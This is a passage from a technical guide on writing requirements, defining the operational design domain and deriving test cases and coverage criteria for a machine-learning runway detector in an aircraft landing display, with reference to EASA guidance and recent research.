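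Suppose the component needs six detections. If the model missed the sign in 12% of images, and misses in the 12 images were independent, the component would overlook fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. But successive images of a sign look much alike and, as Pai notes, a model that has stopped learning always gives the same response to the same input. If all 12 images were identical, the model would miss the sign in all of them or none, and the component would overlook 12% of signs. Developers cannot convert an error rate per image into a rate per sign or per approach without evidence of how errors cluster.

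For the landing display, failures are counted per approach, so the conversion isn't needed. An approach counts as one failure if any reported corner is more than 8 pixels off in any image, however many images are affected.

### From the operational domain to the ODD

A frozen model has no randomness of its own, so its failure probability comes entirely from the inputs it meets. Pai defines it as

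Pr(failure) = Σ w(x) · Pr(x)

where the sum runs over all inputs x, Pr(x) is the probability of meeting x in operation, and w(x) is 1 if the model's response to x is wrong and 0 if it is right. The same model can therefore meet its requirement at one airport and fail it at another. Suppose the runway detector errs on 1 in 2,000 daytime approaches and 1 in 200 at dusk. If a tenth of approaches take place at dusk, it errs on 0.95 in 1,000 overall, just within its allowance. If a fifth do, it errs on 1.4 in 1,000. A failure rate is incomplete unless developers also state the conditions and how often each occurs.

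The landing display's OD covers approaches to paved runways by day, at dusk and at night, in any weather in which the aircraft may land. When developers refine it into the detector's ODD, EASA asks them to trace each ODD parameter to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one. Parameters such as image contrast and blur from a vibrating camera have none. ODD ranges are often narrower than the OD's, and occasionally wider if training on a broader range improves the model. The landing display's developers leave out night and snow and divide the remaining conditions into levels.

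| ODD parameter | Levels |
|---|---|
| Distance from the runway | 0.1–0.5, 0.5–1, 1–2 and 2–3 nautical miles |
| Lateral offset | Left of, on and right of the centreline |
| Light | Day, dusk |
| Visibility | Over 10 km, 5–10 km, 3–5 km |
| Runway surface | Dry, wet |
| Precipitation | None, rain |

The ODD also has to record dependencies, such as the link between visibility and distance, or the fact that steady rain makes a runway wet.

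Cappi and colleagues show how much work it takes to refine requirements for a camera. They began with a cone-shaped region of approach positions, from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles out and up to 4° to either side, and ranges for the descent angle and the aircraft's pitch, roll and yaw. A neural network receives only an image, so they used the geometry and the camera's focal length to work out where in the image a runway can appear. Developers also have to translate weather into image properties such as brightness and contrast. They have to justify each of these translations.

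Practical constraints also shape an ODD. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses the same landing task but limits it to clear daylight without fog or other adverse weather, partly because of the image-generation tool's limits. This restriction is reasonable in research, but in a product, system engineers would have to agree to it and the aircraft would need a way to recognise fog.

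With the ODD fixed, developers can write out the detector's main requirements.

| ID | Kind | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| RWY-1 | Safety | On at most 1 in 1,000 approaches within the ODD, the detector shall report a runway corner more than 8 pixels from its true position. |
| RWY-2 | Functional | For each image, the detector shall report the pixel coordinates of the four runway corners, or "no runway". |
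| RWY-3 | Functional | On at most 1 in 20 approaches within the ODD, the detector shall report "no runway" while the whole runway is in view. |
| RWY-4 | Operational | The ML constituent shall report "outside ODD" from the end of dusk until dawn, and whenever the airport reports snow or visibility below 3 km. |
| RWY-5 | Interface | The detector shall accept ten images a second, each 4,000 pixels wide and covering 60°. |

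RWY-4 relies on the clock and the airport's weather report because both are easy to check. EASA considers the limits of an ODD fairly simple to monitor when the inputs are a few numbers, but much harder when they are images. The drawback of using the airport's report is that it can miss a patch of fog.

### Two methods for defining the conditions

EASA requires an OD and an ODD but does not prescribe how to produce them. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a top-down method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. Developers first describe the users, their tasks and typical scenarios. They derive the OD from these descriptions, then break the system into functions, mark the ones that use machine learning and write an ODD for each ML constituent. Both domains are tables whose rows each give an attribute, its range and unit, and whether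 the system includes or excludes that condition. The ODD table adds columns for each attribute's statistical distribution and the sensor that supplies the attribute.

The method was tried on PYCASX, a research system that warns pilots of mid-air collisions and uses neural networks to compress large tables of advice. The refinement changed some attributes considerably. The system's operational domain (OD) covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but the network that advises pilots to climb or descend needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft. If each aircraft moves vertically toward the other at 5,000 feet per minute, the gap between them shrinks by 10,000 feet over the network's 60-second look-ahead period. The network's operational design domain (ODD) therefore covers relative altitudes of up to 10,000 feet above or below.

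Werner and colleagues then checked the result against requirements they had drawn from EASA's objectives. They report that it fully met 72.2% of them and partly met the rest (their table shows eight of eleven fully met). For the network that advises turns, their ODD has 16 attributes, compared with six in an earlier ODD from the European research project MLEAP. The extra attributes are useful because the earlier ODD does not, for example, restrict the other aircraft to aeroplanes, so the data could include helicopters without anyone having decided to include them.

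This table makes two weak assumptions, that the pilot's reaction time is zero and that satellite positions contain no error. Most of its distribution column is empty because it depends on data not yet collected. The format also cannot make one parameter's range depend on another's, so for the landing display, developers would have to record the link between visibility and distance somewhere else.

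Experts may not know such links in advance, and this is the case for starting from data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded operating condition as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. They centre a bell-shaped function on every point, with a value of 1 at the point itself that falls towards 0 with distance. If a₁ to a_N are the values of all N functions at a new condition x, the degree to which x belongs to the ODD is

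a(x) = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − a_N)

A condition counts as inside the ODD if a(x) reaches a threshold, which developers set using held-out recorded conditions. They can also supply conditions known to lie outside the ODD, and the method narrows the nearby functions until a(x) falls below a set value at those conditions. Unlike a table of ranges, the region can have holes and curved edges.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial shapes with two to twelve dimensions and on collision-avoidance data like those behind PYCASX, with 622,110 recorded conditions for vertical advice and 385,925 for horizontal. They already knew the correct ODD in both cases. More than 99% of the sampled conditions that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But at the chosen threshold, it left out 41% of the sampled conditions that belong in the vertical ODD and 54% of those that belong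 in the horizontal one, because the recorded data did not cover large parts of either.

The method is conservative, but Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that it finds where data are dense, not where operation is safe. The resulting ODD would include a dangerous condition that pilots often meet and exclude a harmless one that nobody recorded. Werner and colleagues also found EASA unclear on whether applicants may derive an ODD from data. For now, the method is better suited to checking an expert's table than to deriving the ODD itself. On the landing display, it might reveal that dusk approaches in poor visibility are common in service but missing from the recordings.

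Whichever method developers use, EASA wants experts in both the wider system and the ML constituent to review the parameters, ranges and dependencies. They should also confirm that the OD, the ODD and the functional requirements are consistent.

### Requirements on the data

The training images convey part of the detector's intended behaviour, so they need their own requirements. EASA's data quality requirements (DQRs) apply to the runway detector roughly as follows.

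| DQR type | Example for the runway detector |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Images come from the aircraft's own type of camera, or from a simulator that developers have shown to match it. |
| Origin and traceability | Each image has a record of its source flight or simulation and of all later processing. |
| Labelling | Each labelled corner lies within 5 pixels of the true corner. |
| Format and resolution | Images have the width and field of view stated in RWY-5. |
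| Integrity | Checks reveal any image or label that changes in storage or transfer. |
| Completeness and representativeness | The images cover every level of every ODD parameter, in proportions that match operation. |
| Independence | No runway in the test data set appears in the training or validation data sets. |

A tester can compare a reported corner only with its label, not with the true corner, so the pass criterion has to allow for the labelling requirement's 5 pixels of error within the 8-pixel limit. Developers also have to verify the 5-pixel figure, for instance by calculating where the corners of a surveyed runway should appear in images taken from precisely known positions.

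Representativeness is harder to specify because it depends on where the aircraft will fly. Cappi and colleagues point out that the weather in Toulouse and Montreal follows different distributions, so a data set that represents one airport well can misrepresent the other. The required independence between training and test data may vary with risk. EASA is willing to accept some overlap in low-criticality applications but expects strict separation in more critical ones.

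### Requirements that resist definition

Some requirements are easy to understand but hard to measure. A natural one for the landing display would be "the detector shall find the runway whenever it is visible to a pilot". This matches what the pilots expect, but it does not specify which pilot, how long the pilot may look, or whether the pilot knows where the runway should be.

A requirement can be written in formal notation and still be untestable. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) extends FRET, a tool that turns requirements in restricted English into logical formulas, to handle probabilities. In a trial on an aircraft perception system that combines learned and conventional sensors, FRET could express all 21 requirements from an industrial partner. In one, the component that selects between sensors "shall always satisfy accurate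 under ideal conditions". Software can check this requirement for contradictions with others, but no one can test it until engineers define "accurate" and "ideal conditions" in measurable terms.

For visibility, the measurements could come from people. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) bases reliability requirements for machine vision on human performance. Its principle is that if a change to an image, such as added blur, does not stop people from recognising what it shows, it should not stop the model either. Developers of the landing display could show a panel of pilots runway images at decreasing contrast and find the lowest contrast at which 95% of the pilots mark the runway correctly within two seconds. "Visible to a pilot" would then mean "at or above this contrast", which a computer can measure in every test image.

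A test with still images may underestimate pilots, who see a moving scene and know roughly where to look. Contrast is also only one of the things that affect how hard a runway is to see, so a threshold measured in haze may not hold for glare from a wet surface. The result is still far more useful than the original wording, because others can repeat the experiment and argue about the number.

Human performance is a better guide to the conditions in which the detector must work than to its permitted failure rate, which has to come from the safety assessment. If pilots misjudged the runway on 1 in 200 approaches in haze, a detector that matched them would still err five times as often as RWY-1 permits.

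### Returning derived requirements to the safety assessment

EASA expects developers to find more requirements while they prepare data, train the model and implement it. Some of these will be derived requirements. As under DO-178C, developers report these derived requirements to the safety assessors. They should also document that they have validated each one and determined its effect on the system requirements and the safety assessment. Reviewers identify the function each requirement supports so that they can assign it the right failure severity.

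In a typical case, Cappi and colleagues limited an object detector's task to approaches with only one candidate runway, because the detector has no good way of telling which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on. They note that such a restriction has to go back to the system level for negotiation, since it determines which airports the system can serve.

The landing display's developers might prefer to keep the parallel runways. They could look up the intended runway in the aircraft's runway database and crop each image around the runway's expected position, which would also make the detector more accurate. They would see the derived requirement "crop each image using the runway database" as a small change to how the constituent prepares its images.

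A safety assessor would be more concerned that the monitor uses the same database. If an entry is wrong, the detector may mark the wrong runway and the monitor may fail to flag it, so the monitor could miss nearly all errors of this kind instead of 1%. Wrong entries that affected only 1 in 20,000 approaches could then cause misleading guidance at five times the rate the system is allowed. Tests of the detector would not reveal this if the database was correct for every test runway. The assessor could require a second, independently compiled database for the monitor, or reject the cropping and accept that the display will not work at airports with parallel runways.

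## Deriving test cases and pass criteria from the requirements

A test engineer can write the runway detector's tests before anyone trains the detector, because the requirements and the ODD supply both the inputs and the expected results. *Requirements-Based Test Generation* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 267 papers, notes that deriving tests before any code exists can expose ambiguous or inconsistent requirements while they are still easy to correct. With a learned model, developers might otherwise discover the ambiguity only after collecting and labelling the wrong images.

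### From a requirement to its test cases

Engineers first split the requirement into a precondition (when it applies) and a postcondition (what must then be true of the output). The precondition determines which images the testers need, and the postcondition becomes the pass criterion. In RWY-3, the limit on missed runways, the precondition is that the aircraft is on an approach within the ODD and the whole runway is in view. The postcondition is that the detector must report the runway's corners, with exceptions on at most 1 in 20 approaches.

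RWY-1 is more awkward to test because its precondition depends partly on the detector's output. If the approach is within the ODD and the detector reports corners, each corner shall lie within 8 pixels of its true position. A detector that always outputs "no runway" can therefore never violate RWY-1, so testers should also count every approach they use for RWY-1 towards RWY-3.

Next, the testers partition the conditions into classes using the levels in the ODD table. Yang and colleagues distinguish abstract test cases, which describe inputs in general terms, from concrete ones, which contain actual values. For example, "an approach at dusk to a wet runway" is an abstract test case, and a particular recorded approach with labelled corners is a concrete one. One concrete case per class was enough for the altitude alert, but the detector needs many because it may perform differently on two wet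 runways.

The testers then choose four kinds of input: normal inputs from typical conditions, boundary inputs from the limits of the ODD, adverse inputs from difficult conditions inside it, and out-of-domain inputs from conditions it excludes. EASA's *Concept Paper* calls for all four at some point in verification. It gives snow as an example of adverse weather within an ODD, but the landing display's ODD excludes snow, so a snowy approach is an out-of-domain test for this detector.

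Boundaries are less sharp here than for the altitude alert, where 10,300 and 10,301 feet had different expected results. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents a public set of about 110,000 simulated runway images, made by rendering the same aircraft positions in three virtual globes and two flight simulators. Each tool puts the runway in a slightly different place, so a position near the edge of the permitted approach cone can be inside it in one tool and outside it in another. The team therefore added an "Extended ODD" band with tolerance margins around the cone and labelled it separately. The landing display's testers could put a similar band around the 3-nautical-mile limit, which would settle whether a failure at 3.01 miles counts.

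Testers can create out-of-domain test inputs by negating the ODD's conditions one at a time. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* lists conditions that suit this method: the runway has distinctive markings, the aircraft is in the approach cone of only one runway, nothing hides the runway, and the approach takes place in clear daylight. Negating these gives a runway with worn-off markings, two parallel runways, a runway partly behind a hill, and an approach at dusk. If a test broke several conditions at once, the testers could not tell which violation the system had detected.

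Finally, the testers set the expected result before they run the test. Anyone who sees the output first may be inclined to accept it, because a corner that is 10 pixels off looks fine on a screen 4,000 pixels wide.

Fixing the expected results exposes three gaps in the landing display's requirements:

- RWY-4 requires the report "outside ODD" at night, in snow and in poor visibility, but does not forbid it at other times. A constituent that added "outside ODD" to every output could meet all five requirements and leave the pilots without guidance. The developers add "and at no other time", much as R1 for the altitude alert ended with "and off otherwise".
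- In 3 km visibility, haze hides a runway 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) away, even though it lies within the camera's frame. RWY-3 does not settle whether such a runway is "in view". The developers decide that it is in view only if its contrast reaches the threshold measured with the panel of pilots.
- If the aircraft meets a patch of fog that the airport's report omits, no requirement specifies an output. The testers should take this to the safety assessors and not make up an expected result themselves.

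### Sets of inputs and single failures

RWY-1 allows 1 failure in 1,000 approaches, so the result of a single approach cannot establish whether the detector meets the requirement. The test case is therefore a set of approaches, with one pass criterion for each approach and another for the set. An approach passes if every reported corner in every image is within the pixel limit. The set passes if the number of failed approaches is within a limit that depends on the size of the set and the confidence the assessors require.

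The metric has to match the requirement. Suppose the detector is 2 pixels off on 99 approaches and 200 pixels off on the hundredth. Its average error is about 4 pixels, half the limit, but it has failed on 1 approach in 100, ten times the rate RWY-1 allows.

When a requirement allows no errors, a single failure is still enough to show that the system does not meet it. RWY-2 specifies the form of the output, so the detector fails it by reporting three corners for even one image. One failure is also enough for RWY-4, which depends on a clock and a weather report and needs no machine learning.

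One failure is also enough to fail the test when the input is always the same. A frozen model that detects a runway in the black frame from a failed camera will do so every time a camera fails that way. The developers therefore add a derived requirement, RWY-6: if every pixel of an image has the same value, the detector shall report "no runway". They send it to the safety assessors, and the testers allow no failures.

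Failures within the allowance can still be serious if they have a common cause. Suppose the detector fails on 4 of 5,000 approaches, or 0.8 in 1,000, and these four are the only approaches in the set with a low sun over a wet runway. At an airport where those conditions are common on winter evenings, pilots could see the failure repeatedly. EASA requires applicants to justify discrepancies in test results, so the testers must explain all four failures even though the total is within the allowance.

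### Knowing the right answer

Software testers call the source of the expected result a test oracle. The oracle for the altitude alert was subtraction, but testing the detector requires someone to know the true positions of the runway's corners.

People can mark the runway edges by hand, but a runway 45 metres wide spans only about 31 pixels at 3 nautical miles, so even a small labelling error matters. Consistent errors are worse. If the labelling team marks the edge of the paint instead of the edge of the pavement in both the training and the test images, the detector will learn the mistake and the tests will score it as correct.

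A simulator can calculate the runway corners' positions if its map is accurate. Bougacha and colleagues started from an open database of the world's runway corners, but its positions were typically wrong by a few metres, which made their labels unusable. For each image source, they placed a virtual camera directly above each runway end, discarded poor images, trained a detector on 500 hand-labelled examples to find the corners, and projected the detected corners back into coordinates. For the landing display, a corner recorded 5 metres too far sideways would shift the label by about 3 pixels at 3 nautical miles and about 20 pixels at half a mile. To keep labels within 5 pixels at half a mile, the developers need to know each corner's position to within about 1.2 metres.

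Where a model replaces an existing calculation, the original calculation can serve as the oracle. For example, the PYCASX networks compress tables of collision-avoidance advice, so testers can look up the right answer in the tables. EASA prefers real test data, with synthetic data as a complement, but it lets the test data for such surrogate models come entirely from a high-fidelity model. No existing algorithm finds runways well enough to serve as the oracle for the runway detector, but for surveyed runways, the geometric calculation used to check the labels can also supply the right answer.

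### When the labels may be wrong

RWY-1 limits the true error, but testers measure the distance from the reported corner to a label that may be 5 pixels off. The two distances can therefore differ by up to 5 pixels:

measured error − 5 ≤ true error ≤ measured error + 5

| Measured error | Possible true error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| At most 3 pixels | At most 8 pixels | Certain pass |
| More than 3 and up to 13 pixels | Above or below 8 pixels | Undecided |
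| More than 13 pixels | More than 8 pixels | Certain failure |

A tester who compared the measured error directly with the 8-pixel limit could pass a corner that was 13 pixels off. Only a measured error of at most 3 pixels guarantees that the true error is within the limit.

A perfect detector could fail this safe criterion of 3 pixels, because it would report the true corner, which can be 5 pixels from the label. With a limit of L pixels and labels accurate to b pixels, the criterion is L − b, so a perfect detector is sure to meet it only if b is at most L/2. The data quality requirement of 5 pixels is therefore too loose for a limit of 8. With labels accurate to 1 pixel, measured errors of up to 7 pixels would pass and only those between 7 and 9 would remain undecided.

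The problem grows with the length of the approach. At 120 knots, flying from 3 nautical miles to 0.1 takes 87 seconds, and the camera takes 870 images in that time, with 3,480 corners in total. One undecided corner leaves the whole approach undecided. If most labels are much more accurate than the 5-pixel bound requires, the testers can re-measure the few undecided corners with a more accurate method. If not, the developers should tighten the label accuracy requirement for the test data set, though the training labels can stay as they are.

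Testers should set the rule for re-measuring labels in advance. A team that checks labels only when the detector appears to fail will remove false failures but leave false passes in place, which makes the detector look better than it is.

### Testing without labels

A metamorphic relation is a known relationship between the outputs for two related inputs. Testers can use it to find errors without knowing the correct output for either input. If they shift an image 40 pixels to the left, the true runway corners also move 40 pixels to the left, and if they darken it slightly, the corners stay where they are. Mirroring the image also moves the corners predictably, but it reverses the painted runway numbers and produces a scene that pilots won't encounter.

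The tolerance follows from RWY-1. Suppose the testers shift an image, run the detector on both versions and undo the shift in the second output. If both outputs were within 8 pixels of the true corner, they would be within 16 pixels of each other. A difference of more than 16 pixels proves that at least one output breaks the 8-pixel limit, but it doesn't show which one.

Other applications rarely have a bound like this. *Metamorphic Testing of Learned Spatial Surrogates for Transit Accessibility* (2026) tests a model that predicts how changes to public transport affect accessibility, checking eight relations on 50 generated sets of scenes. In one pair of scenes, both have the same bus stops but only one has the bus links between them, so the predicted gains should differ. The thresholds are conventions, and a pass applies only to the cases tested.

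Metamorphic tests can also miss errors that a model makes consistently. A detector that marks the parallel taxiway instead of the runway in both versions of an image passes every shift test, so these tests can supplement labelled images but not replace them.

### Generating test images from requirements

Test sets often contain few images that meet a rare precondition. In *RBT4DNN*, Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues (2025) generate more from the text of the requirement, which they write as an if-then rule. One example, for a model that drives a car, forbids accelerating when another vehicle is at most 10 metres ahead in the same lane. They based it on a Virginia law against following too closely, but chose a distance shorter than the law permits and did not require braking. Any violation of the requirement therefore also violates the law, although the requirement doesn't cover the whole law.

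The method first labels each training image with terms from a glossary, such as "in the same lane". For driving images, software takes the terms from a graph of the objects in the scene and their relations. For animal images, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about each term. The method then selects the training images that meet the precondition and uses them to fine-tune Flux, a model that generates images from text. The tuned generator produces new images using the precondition as its prompt. The testers run the model under test on these images, and a test passes if the output meets the postcondition.

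Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements for four data sets.

| Data set | Requirements | Example | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 6 | Label a very thick 3 as a 3 | About 97% of tests passed, but fewer for very thick 7s |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 6 | Recognise glasses on a person who also wears a hat | Fewer than 90% passed for two requirements with human labels, and for four with automatic labels |
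| SGSM (simulated driving) | 7 | Slow down for a red or yellow light | No failures for two requirements, 99.7% passed for two more, and many failures for three |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 4 | Label an animal with feathers, wings, a beak and two legs as some kind of bird | Three models passed 93.7% to 99.5% of tests |

They measured precondition match and realism on the first three data sets. Classifiers trained to recognise the glossary terms classified 91.9% of the images as meeting their preconditions, but only 82.3% of the driving images. They measured realism with the Kernel Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. Fine-tuning improved the score by an average of 75% for digits and driving. For faces, which Flux already generated well, it improved the score by 1.3% with automatic labels and 26.4% with human ones.

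The tests produced failures for 17 of the 19 requirements in these data sets. False positives made up less than 11.5% of all tests, but they can make up a much larger share of the failures. For a requirement to accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is within 10 metres ahead, 11.3% of the tests failed. Mozumder and colleagues inspected 30 of these failures, and every image showed a vehicle within 10 metres. The generator had not learned the distance, and the model was right not to accelerate. When they removed pictures with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the fine-tuning data, only 1 test in 1,000 failed, and that image did not meet the precondition either. A tester who adopts the method should ask what share of the failures are false, because that determines how much inspection they need.

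The red-light requirement failed for a different reason. The images met the precondition, but the light was so far away that a driver would not yet slow down. The fault was in the requirement, and Mozumder and colleagues suggest adding a distance to it, such as "within 25 meters".

For the runway detector, this method suits RWY-3 better than RWY-1. If a generated image shows a wet runway at dusk, "no runway" is clearly the wrong answer, but nobody knows the correct positions of the runway's corners to within a few pixels.

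Editing an existing image avoids this problem if the runway stays in place, because the old labels still apply. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with a NASA researcher, starts from images on which the model meets a requirement and uses an image editor to change something the requirement doesn't mention. The postcondition should still hold after the edit, as in a metamorphic relation. A vision-language model then compares the edited images on which the model fails with the originals and groups the changes that the failures have in common. If colour seems to matter, the next round tries individual colours.

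They applied the method to the simulated driving images, a NASA test rover and pictures from Mars. Of the edited images, 93.4% still met their preconditions. The driving model wrongly accelerated towards the vehicle in front in 39.7% of tests when that vehicle was green, and in 10.5% when it was a truck. A dust storm caused the Mars model to miss big rocks in 2.4% of tests. Overall, 16.3% of tests failed, but this average overstates how often the models fail because it excludes several combinations of requirement and feature that produced no failures in the first round.

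A dependence on vehicle colour is the same kind of learned shortcut as the snow rule in the bear classifier. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that test data alone cannot readily distinguish a model that has learned a general rule from one that relies on a coincidence. Changing one feature at a time reveals some of these coincidences, but only for features that a person or the comparison software selects.

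### Whether failures on synthetic images count

An applicant might dismiss a failure on a generated image because the image is not a real photograph, and the green-light tests show that this objection can be correct. Even if the images are flawless, the generator does not produce conditions with the same frequency as aircraft meet them. A model that fails on a tenth of generated dusk images will therefore not necessarily fail on a tenth of dusk approaches.

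Failures on generated images can help engineers find faults even where they can't be used to estimate failure rates. An engineer can check that a failing image is realistic and meets the precondition, then collect real images with the same feature. Suppose generated images suggest that the runway detector fails when the sun glares off a wet surface. If recorded flights confirm failures on 40% of such approaches, and such glare occurs on 1 approach in 200, then glare alone causes 2 failures in 1,000 approaches, twice the allowance in RWY-1. Neither number comes from the generated images, but without them the testers might never have looked at glare.

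Passes on synthetic images are weaker evidence, because the generator may omit what makes the real condition difficult. The image source also limits which conditions testers can try. Bougacha and colleagues kept to good weather partly because virtual globes cannot simulate clouds or changing weather, although flight simulators can. They also discarded images in which the camera was inside a hillside or the runway markings were missing. Testers should check for such faults before they run the detector, so that its output cannot influence which images they keep.

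### Drafting tests with language models

Language models can also help derive tests from requirements. Vector (2026), which sells testing tools for conventional software, has released a workflow that matches requirements to the functions that implement them and drafts unit tests, both subject to an engineer's approval. *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements* (2026) uses language models to formalise regulations so that compliance tests can be derived from them. A survey, *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (2026), notes that learned methods can work directly on ordinary prose but involve new trade-offs in traceability, determinism and trust.

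For the runway detector, a language model could quickly draft abstract test cases from the requirements and the ODD table. Engineers would have to link each expected result to a requirement and store the approved tests, not just the prompt, because the same prompt may produce different tests next time. The greater risk is that the drafted tests assume a meaning for "in view" in RWY-3 without stating it, and look plausible enough that nobody notices the requirement is ambiguous. Asking the model to list ambiguities before it drafts any tests would reduce this risk.

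### Test cases for the runway detector

The table gives at least one illustrative test case for each requirement. For RWY-1, a reported corner passes if it is at most 3 pixels from its label and fails if it is more than 13 pixels away. Testers re-measure corners that fall in between. "Allowance" is the number of failed approaches permitted for a set of that size.

| Test | Requirement | Kind | Input | Pass criterion | Source of the right answer |
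|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | RWY-1 | Normal | Recorded approaches by day, in good visibility | Failed approaches within the allowance | Surveyed corners and measured aircraft positions |
| T2 | RWY-1 | Boundary | Approaches from 3 nautical miles in 3 km visibility | As T1; "no runway" is acceptable while haze hides the runway | Simulator with calibrated corners |
| T3 | RWY-1 | Adverse | Approaches at dusk in rain, to wet runways | As T1, with every failure explained | Recorded flights, with simulated ones as a complement |
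| T4 | RWY-1 | Metamorphic | Pairs of images, one shifted by 40 pixels | Outputs differ by at most 16 pixels once the shift is undone | None needed |
| T5 | RWY-2 | Normal | Every image from T1 to T3 | Four pairs of coordinates or "no runway", without exception | The requirement |
| T6 | RWY-3 | Normal and adverse | Approaches from T1 and T3 with the whole runway in view | Approaches with a missed runway within the allowance | Runway position and measured contrast |
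| T7 | RWY-4 | Out of domain | One minute after the end of dusk; reported snow; reported visibility of 2,900 metres | "Outside ODD" in each case, without exception | Clock and airport report |
| T8 | RWY-4 | Boundary | One minute before the end of dusk; reported visibility of 3,000 metres | No report of "outside ODD", without exception | Clock and airport report |
| T9 | RWY-5 | Normal | Ten full-size images a second for a whole approach, on the target hardware | The detector accepts every image | Count of images sent |
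| T10 | RWY-6 | Robustness | All-black and all-white frames | "No runway", without exception | The requirement |

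## Covering the operating conditions

The ten tests for the runway detector check all six of its requirements, so they achieve full requirement coverage. Engineers demonstrate this by tracing each requirement to at least one verification case. The measure is easy to satisfy, because T1 alone would count as coverage of RWY-1, even though T1 takes place by day in good visibility and RWY-1 also applies at dusk and in rain.

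Testers therefore have to cover the ODD as well. EASA wants the test data to be complete and representative across the ODD, but gives no figure for either. A data set is complete if it contains every relevant combination of conditions, and representative if the conditions appear in the same proportions as in operation. Covering the ODD does not guarantee requirement coverage either, because testers could fly every combination of conditions in the ODD and never give the detector the black frame that RWY-6 is about.

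### Completeness without representativeness, and the reverse

A test set can be complete without being representative. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy would be 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Both sets contain cats and dogs, but neither matches the proportions in Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs. A customer there would see an accuracy of 90.7%.

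The same can happen with the runway detector from the earlier example, which errs on 1 in 2,000 daytime approaches and 1 in 200 at dusk. It meets RWY-1 because only a tenth of approaches take place at dusk. If the testers flew equally often in every combination of conditions, half of their approaches would be at dusk and they would measure 2.75 errors in 1,000. They would reject a detector that meets its requirement, unless they weighted the results by how often each condition occurs in service.

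A representative set can also be incomplete. A set of 5,000 approaches picked at random from real operations would have about the right proportions. But if a combination of conditions occurs on 1 in 20,000 approaches, the set would have a 78% chance of containing no example of it.

Wiesbrock objects to choosing tests by combinations alone, because the results then support no statistical claim about the system in use. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) describes the same property more neutrally. It defines combinatorial coverage as the proportion of valid combinations that appear in a data set, a measure based on set theory instead of probability. The objection is right for RWY-1, which limits a rate. But testers also want to find faults, and for that they need to test rare combinations more often than they occur in use. The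 simplest solution is to keep two test sets, a random sample for estimating the failure rate and a second set chosen to cover combinations the sample misses.

### Counting pairs

The landing display's ODD has six parameters with 4, 3, 2, 3, 2 and 2 levels, which gives 288 full combinations. EASA's performance evaluation only has to cover all pairs of parameters. Six parameters form 15 pairs, such as light with visibility, and each of these contains several pairs of values. Light has two levels and visibility has three, so together they have six. Multiplying each parameter's levels by the total levels of the parameters below it in the ODD table gives the number of pairs of values:

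4 × 12 + 3 × 9 + 2 × 7 + 3 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 105

One of these pairs, rain on a dry runway, cannot occur in steady rain. Excluding it leaves 104 pairs and 216 full combinations.

EASA's wording could also refer to just the 15 pairs of parameters. A team could then count light and visibility as covered after one approach in clear daylight, so an assessor should require coverage of the pairs of values.

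The idea of testing small combinations comes from ordinary software, where most failures depend on only a few inputs. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found over 90% of failures. Covering every pair can take far fewer runs than covering every full combination. Each approach to the runway passes through all four distance levels, so nine approaches can cover all 104 pairs if the aircraft stays at one lateral offset throughout.

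| Approach | Offset | Visibility | Light | Surface | Precipitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Over 10 km | Dusk | Wet | Rain |
| 2 | Left | 5–10 km | Day | Dry | None |
| 3 | Left | 3–5 km | Day | Wet | None |
| 4 | Centre | Over 10 km | Day | Wet | None |
| 5 | Centre | 5–10 km | Day | Wet | Rain |
| 6 | Centre | 3–5 km | Dusk | Dry | None |
| 7 | Right | Over 10 km | Day | Dry | None |
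| 8 | Right | 5–10 km | Dusk | Wet | None |
| 9 | Right | 3–5 km | Day | Wet | Rain |

Suppose the detector sometimes fails when dusk, a wet runway and visibility of 3–5 km coincide, because haze and low light hide the runway's edges while reflections create false ones. The table contains dusk with a wet runway (approaches 1 and 8), dusk with poor visibility (6) and a wet runway with poor visibility (3 and 9), but not all three together, so the detector could pass all nine approaches. If the three conditions coincide on 1 in 100 approaches in service and the detector fails on a quarter of those, it fails on 2.5 in 1,000 approaches, two and a half times the limit in RWY-1.

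Covering every possible combination of three values would take at least 18 approaches. The landing display's testers may as well cover all 216 full combinations, because 54 approaches are enough for that, and they need thousands anyway to verify a limit of 1 failure in 1,000. The difficulty is finding real approaches in rare weather, though a simulator can fill some of those gaps. Covering only pairs of values is more useful when an ODD has too many parameters to cover in full.

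One approach per pair is still too few to evaluate performance. An assessor should check the number of approaches and failures for each pair, and ask how the developers chose the levels. If they merged visibility of 3–5 km with 5–10 km, they would have fewer pairs to cover but might never test in visibility of 3–5 km.

Testers can also use combinations to compare two data sets. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes set-difference coverage, the proportion of combinations in one data set that are missing from another. If the test set contains rain at dusk and the training set does not, a model that fails in those conditions probably needs more training data.

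### Dividing the ODD into cells

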